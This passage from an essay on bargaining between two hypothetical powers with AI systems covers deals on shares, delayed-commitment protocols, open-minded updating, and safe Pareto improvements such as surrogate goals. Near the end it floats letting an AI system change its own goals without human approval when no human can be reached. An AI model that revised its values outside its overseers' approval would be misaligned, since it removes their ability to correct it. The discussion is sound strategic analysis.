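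The countries can also make a deal that depends on what they conclude after reflection. To adapt one of Forethought's examples, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that both will conclude that digital minds matter. Norland would then value each unit of resources a hundred times as much, while Sorland would value it the same as before. Each has 50 units. Sorland promises Norland all 50 of its units if they reach that conclusion, in return for 6 of Norland's if they don't. Norland's expected value rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Sorland's from 50 to 50.4.

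For this to work, somebody has to reflect on the question, and both countries have to accept the result. They could agree on the question's wording and on tests of fairness, then put the question to an AI model they both trust. But they might argue over which model to use for as long as they would have argued over the shares.

### Safeguards against deciding too soon

Norland might agree to a share before it understands what the share is worth. Forethought compares this with the reasons we don't let children sign long employment contracts or get tattoos. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

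Regret alone doesn't show that a deal was a mistake. A homeowner whose house never burns down has lost money on insurance but was right to buy it. The concern is that a wiser Norland would reject the reasoning behind its decision, whoever won.

The simplest safeguard is to agree only on who owns what, not on how the owners will use it. Norland could then keep reflecting on everything a sealed system would have fixed, except how much it needs. The parties could also agree to void the deal if a future AI model judged it a bad decision given what they knew when they signed. They would have to make sure the model could distinguish a bad decision from bad luck, since the loser will always claim the decision was bad.

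A cap limits the damage from any mistake. Forethought suggests that no individual should be able to stake more than, say, 10 per cent of an eventual claim. The same cap would preserve much of the benefit in the example of the two powers. If the winner had to hand over only 1,000 of its 10,000 units, each power's prospects would be worth about as much as a guaranteed 3,000. That is less than the 5,000 from an equal split, but thirty times what the gamble is worth without a deal.

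An expiry date is more troublesome, because a country that has grown stronger can demand more when the agreement comes up for renewal. But an expiry date also lets the parties correct mistakes, and they may be unwilling to sign without one. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

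Suppose the two powers agree on 5,000 each for twenty years, and one of them is a 90 per cent favourite by the end. If each then takes the least it would accept plus half the surplus, the stronger gets about 6,990 and the weaker 3,010. If the favourite's chance is 99 per cent, the split is 9,560 to 440. Neither power knows at the start which it will be, so the first prospect is worth a certain 4,590 to each, and the second a certain 2,050. Each therefore loses little from expiry if the eventual lead is modest and a lot if it is overwhelming. Both powers also have a reason to race for the stronger position as the expiry date approaches, which could wreck the agreement before it runs out.

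### Why merging companies fix the price first

Norland and Sorland could avoid part of this problem by settling their shares permanently and leaving other terms for later. Buyers and sellers of large companies usually agree on the price before the other terms, although standard contract theory recommends first finding the terms that create the most value and then using the price to divide it.

Higbee, Jennejohn and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Price or Price the Fix?*, surveyed 87 merger lawyers. The median lawyer reported that 80 per cent of negotiations began from a term sheet, a short preliminary agreement. About 85 to 90 per cent of term sheets already contained the price. That price may be less firm than Higbee and colleagues suggest. They write that even requests to change it are uncommon, but when asked how often either side tried to reopen the main financial terms, 67 per cent of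 the lawyers answered "sometimes" and only 16 per cent "almost never".

Their explanation is that good terms take work to find. If the price is still open when one company finds a valuable clause, the stronger bargainer can take much of the gain by adjusting the price. A company that expects this won't look very hard. In their simplest model, each side looks for terms that benefit only itself. If the buyer has a quarter of the bargaining power, it searches only a quarter as hard when the price is settled last as it would if the price were settled first, and the seller searches three-quarters as hard. Both do better if they fix the price first.

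Norland could gain in the same way. With its share secure, it could tell Sorland that it cares more about metal than living space, without fearing that Sorland would use this to reopen the division. But in the model, the weaker company generally prefers to leave the price until last when each company can find only terms that help both equally, because the stronger one then does more of the searching.

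Higbee and colleagues also tested the explanation using a court ruling. In *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013), the Supreme Court of Delaware held that a party who signs a preliminary agreement and then demands drastically better terms in bad faith may owe the other party its expected profit from the deal. If this made prices firmer, lawyers in Delaware deals should have worked harder to tailor the other terms. The researchers compared one important clause across 1,930 deals. After the ruling, its similarity to the 2012 wording fell by about 0.02 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in Delaware deals relative to deals elsewhere.

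This is modest support, because the clause became more like its 2012 version in both groups, though less so in Delaware, and unusual wording isn't necessarily better. Fixing the price first also doesn't guarantee a deal, since the lawyers reported that 35 to 40 per cent of term sheets never led to a final agreement. When a merger falls through, the companies can usually go back to running their own businesses, but Norland and Sorland would want their division to stand even if talks about the remaining terms failed.

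### Commitments that take effect after a delay

If Sorland won't agree on shares, Norland could make a demand that becomes binding only later. Under a protocol called Boomerang, parties register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each arrived. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and the party that made it can withdraw it before then.

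Each party submits its final decision before its period ends, coded so that nobody can read it until the deadline has passed. Only the party that registered second can make its decision depend on the other's.

Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken throw out their steering wheels a second apart, before either has seen the other do it. Normally they would crash, but here each wheel comes back after a minute and its driver can catch it. The second driver decides to catch his unless the first driver catches hers. She lets hers go, so he catches his and swerves. In this example, she scores 10 and he scores −20, whereas each would have scored −100 in a crash.

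Another rule lets the first driver make his decision depend on the second driver's. He could then offer to stop his car, announce that she is the braver driver and give her one point if she stops too. She would get 11 points and he would get −1, which is better for both than if he had simply swerved.

Norland and Sorland would need a delay longer than the time they take to inspect each other's systems. If inspection takes six months, a delay of a year leaves six months to react. Suppose this prevented four-fifths of collisions and Norland had registered first in half of those cases. Sealing its values would then be worth 0.41 instead of 0.37, which is still less than waiting. The delay makes a collision less likely but doesn't improve Norland's values, unless Norland spends the year examining them and is willing to withdraw.

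The protocol also makes commitments more tempting, because it makes them safer. On the same assumptions, Norland would commit for gain whenever q is above 0.84, down from 0.92 without the protocol. More countries would therefore register demands, and they would still race to be first because the first to register still gets the larger share.

The designer of such a system also has to prevent several new races:

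- If a party could shorten its own waiting period, both would hurry to do so. The period therefore has to be the same for everyone.
- A party that submitted its final decision immediately would be hinting that it didn't mean to withdraw. The system should accept decisions only towards the end of the period.
- A party could make its commitment credible early by showing its rival the decision. To discourage this, anyone who learns the decision gets the power to cancel the commitment. But the party could still announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted agent to submit it.
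- If the first party can reject offers until its deadline, it may keep waiting for a better one until the second has no time to make another. The system could set an earlier deadline for offers.

The protocol's most serious weakness is that Norland could ignore the register and seal a system in secret. The protocol works only if commitments outside it are harder to make or less credible. Countries would probably accept the protocol more readily before they know which of them could gain most by being ruthless, which is also why they should agree on shares early.

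### An exit for possibilities nobody had considered

A delay helps only with problems discovered before the deadline. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an agent should do if it commits to a policy and later becomes aware of a possibility that had never occurred to it. A closed-minded agent keeps following its policy, while an open-minded agent asks how probable it should have thought the possibility was at the start, then switches to the policy that would have looked best given that probability.

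In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a rival who can predict what she will do. She scores 0 if the rival swerves, −1 if she swerves and −10 if they crash. She commits to going straight because she assumes that any rival who predicts this will swerve. Then she sees her rival go straight, and realises that some rivals do so whatever they predict. If she should have given such rivals a probability of c at the outset, her commitment was worth −10c on average and a policy of swerving would have been worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if c is above 10 per cent.

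But a rival who can predict this may go straight to make her think of the stubborn type. Alice then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have made the same rival swerve. Macé and colleagues use this case to show that an agent can't always avoid exploitation while following the policy it considers best after improving its understanding. They would rather accept some exploitation than have Alice keep driving at a rival who she now thinks may never swerve.

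Like an escape clause, this exit weakens the commitment. If Alice is sure that she has committed first and that her rival is sensible, being able to change her mind can only hurt her. She could allow for her ignorance in advance by giving some probability to "a rival I haven't thought of", and commit only if the odds still looked good. That would make her more cautious, but it wouldn't help her decide what to do once she had thought of a particular kind of rival.

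The exit gives up less bargaining leverage if it is hard to open. With Alice's scores, a 5 per cent chance of a stubborn rival isn't enough to make her swerve, because going straight has an expected score of −0.5 and swerving scores −1. So to open the exit, Sorland would have to persuade Norland that the new possibility had always been fairly likely, and faking evidence for that would be hard if Norland's investigators were competent.

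Macé and colleagues do not settle whether an agent should also be open-minded about its values, the question that matters most for Norland. They mention that an agent might want to close its mind if openness could lead it to preferences it now rejects. It might also do so because others can predict a fixed policy more easily, or because revising its policy takes too much computation.

Norland could reduce the conflict by letting discoveries about animals or digital minds change what its AI system does with the country's share, but not the share it demands. Sorland would then gain little by staging such a discovery. A narrower exception could let the system revise its demand if evidence showed that Sorland truly couldn't yield, but Norland would lose some leverage.

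### Making a breakdown less costly

Norland can also keep its demand and use a safe Pareto improvement to reduce the damage if the demand fails. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves each party at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the idea with someone choosing, on behalf of friends, which of two games the friends will play. One game may be a safe choice even if nobody can predict how the friends would play either game.

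The Center on Long-Term Risk applies this to its example of the doomsday device. Each agent keeps its demand but adds a clause committing it to attempt a takeover without the device if they fail to agree and the other agent has a matching clause. Two countries could similarly agree to honour the result of a simulated war, or hold a lottery in which each country's chance of winning a territory equals its chance of winning it by fighting.

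Another version is a surrogate goal, which gives rivals something harmless to threaten. Suppose Norland designed its system to dislike a worthless asteroid being painted red slightly more than it dislikes losing a settlement. If painting the asteroid were no harder for Sorland than attacking, Sorland would threaten to paint it instead. Norland's system would concede about as often as before, but if Sorland carried out its threat, Norland would have a red asteroid rather than a lost settlement.

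*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when each side would accept such an arrangement. In one example, two AI assistants must choose one of three slots for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite slot, the meeting doesn't happen and both employers get nothing. A clause that sends them to the third slot after a clash gives each employer 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each party does at least as well by accepting fallbacks that give it as little as the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient deal.

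Suppose the efficient deals available to Norland and Sorland give each of them between 40 and 60 per cent. If both demand 60, a fallback of this kind gives each 40 and leaves the other 20 unused, which raises the breakdown payoff from 10 to 40. It also creates the temptation that Clippy feared in Friendly, because Norland would now gain on average by demanding 60 if Sorland were more than 50 per cent likely to give way. Without the fallback, that likelihood would have to be more than 80 per cent.

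Each country therefore needs some assurance before joining. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses these conditions:

- Norland's demand should be the same whether or not Sorland joins, which the Center calls participation independence. A stricter condition is that Norland demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that Sorland would stay out. Norland could fail the stricter test by demanding 60 from everyone because it expects most rivals to join, when it would otherwise have asked for 50. The Center hasn't settled whether the stricter test is necessary.
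- Neither country should expect a rival that stays out to bargain harder against those willing to use a fallback. The proof assumes this about the parties' beliefs, but a rival that judged others only by whether they used fallbacks might do exactly that.
- They have to accept the same fallback. If Norland insists on a lottery and Sorland on a simulated war, they have another bargaining problem.
- Each must be able to verify what the other would otherwise have demanded, as Clippy needed to. In the proof, both sides can read each other's programs exactly, which is much more than Norland's inspectors can expect to do.

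The Center has also found that one procedure in the 2024 paper offers its fallback too freely, so a rival has little to lose by bargaining harder. The Center thinks making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but hasn't confirmed it. Until Norland has tested a fallback with Sorland, it should treat one as a useful precaution and not use a breakdown payoff of 40 in its calculations.

Researchers are developing versions that may be easier to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let players destroy some of their own gains, pay each other, or make insurance-like contracts with an outsider. They report that these methods substantially outperform earlier ones in experiments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses commitments that others can verify afterward, which might suit countries that can't inspect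 each other's systems quickly.

A fallback preserves Norland's leverage and, if Norland has bound only its demand, its freedom to reflect. It doesn't repair sealed values, so at a q of 0.7, a fallback share of 40 per cent under a sealed system is worth only 28. Sealing can also rule out a fallback. The Center imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could prevent this by letting the system adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't reach any human. Surrogate goals may work only if a party adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment.

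### A checklist for choosing

An adviser can take these steps in order and stop at the first arrangement that gives Norland enough protection.

1. Before making any demand, check whether it would block a later fallback. If Norland wants a surrogate goal, it should adopt one now and show Sorland that its demands haven't risen as a result.
2. Ask whether Sorland would agree on shares today. The best time is while both countries think they could end up the weaker one. Limit the agreement to ownership, and compare the chance that it will hold with what Norland would have left if Sorland broke it.
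3. If the countries need a review date, use it for terms that they may have misunderstood and keep the basic division permanent. If the division itself has to expire, estimate how much stronger either side could become by then.
4. If there is no agreement, compare a bound share with waiting. At a demand for 60 per cent and a breakdown payoff of 10, Norland should wait unless Sorland is more than 80 per cent likely to give way.
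5. If a demand is still worthwhile, bind the share and leave the values open. Delay its effect for longer than Sorland needs to inspect it, provided that Sorland can't use the delay to commit somewhere else.
6. Write down which discoveries would reopen the commitment and who decides whether one has occurred. Remove any exit that Sorland could open with a threat or a staged surprise.
7. Consider fixing values only if they would win a larger share than the bound demand. Divide the smaller share by the larger, and go ahead only if q is above the result. Then fix only the values that produce the extra leverage.
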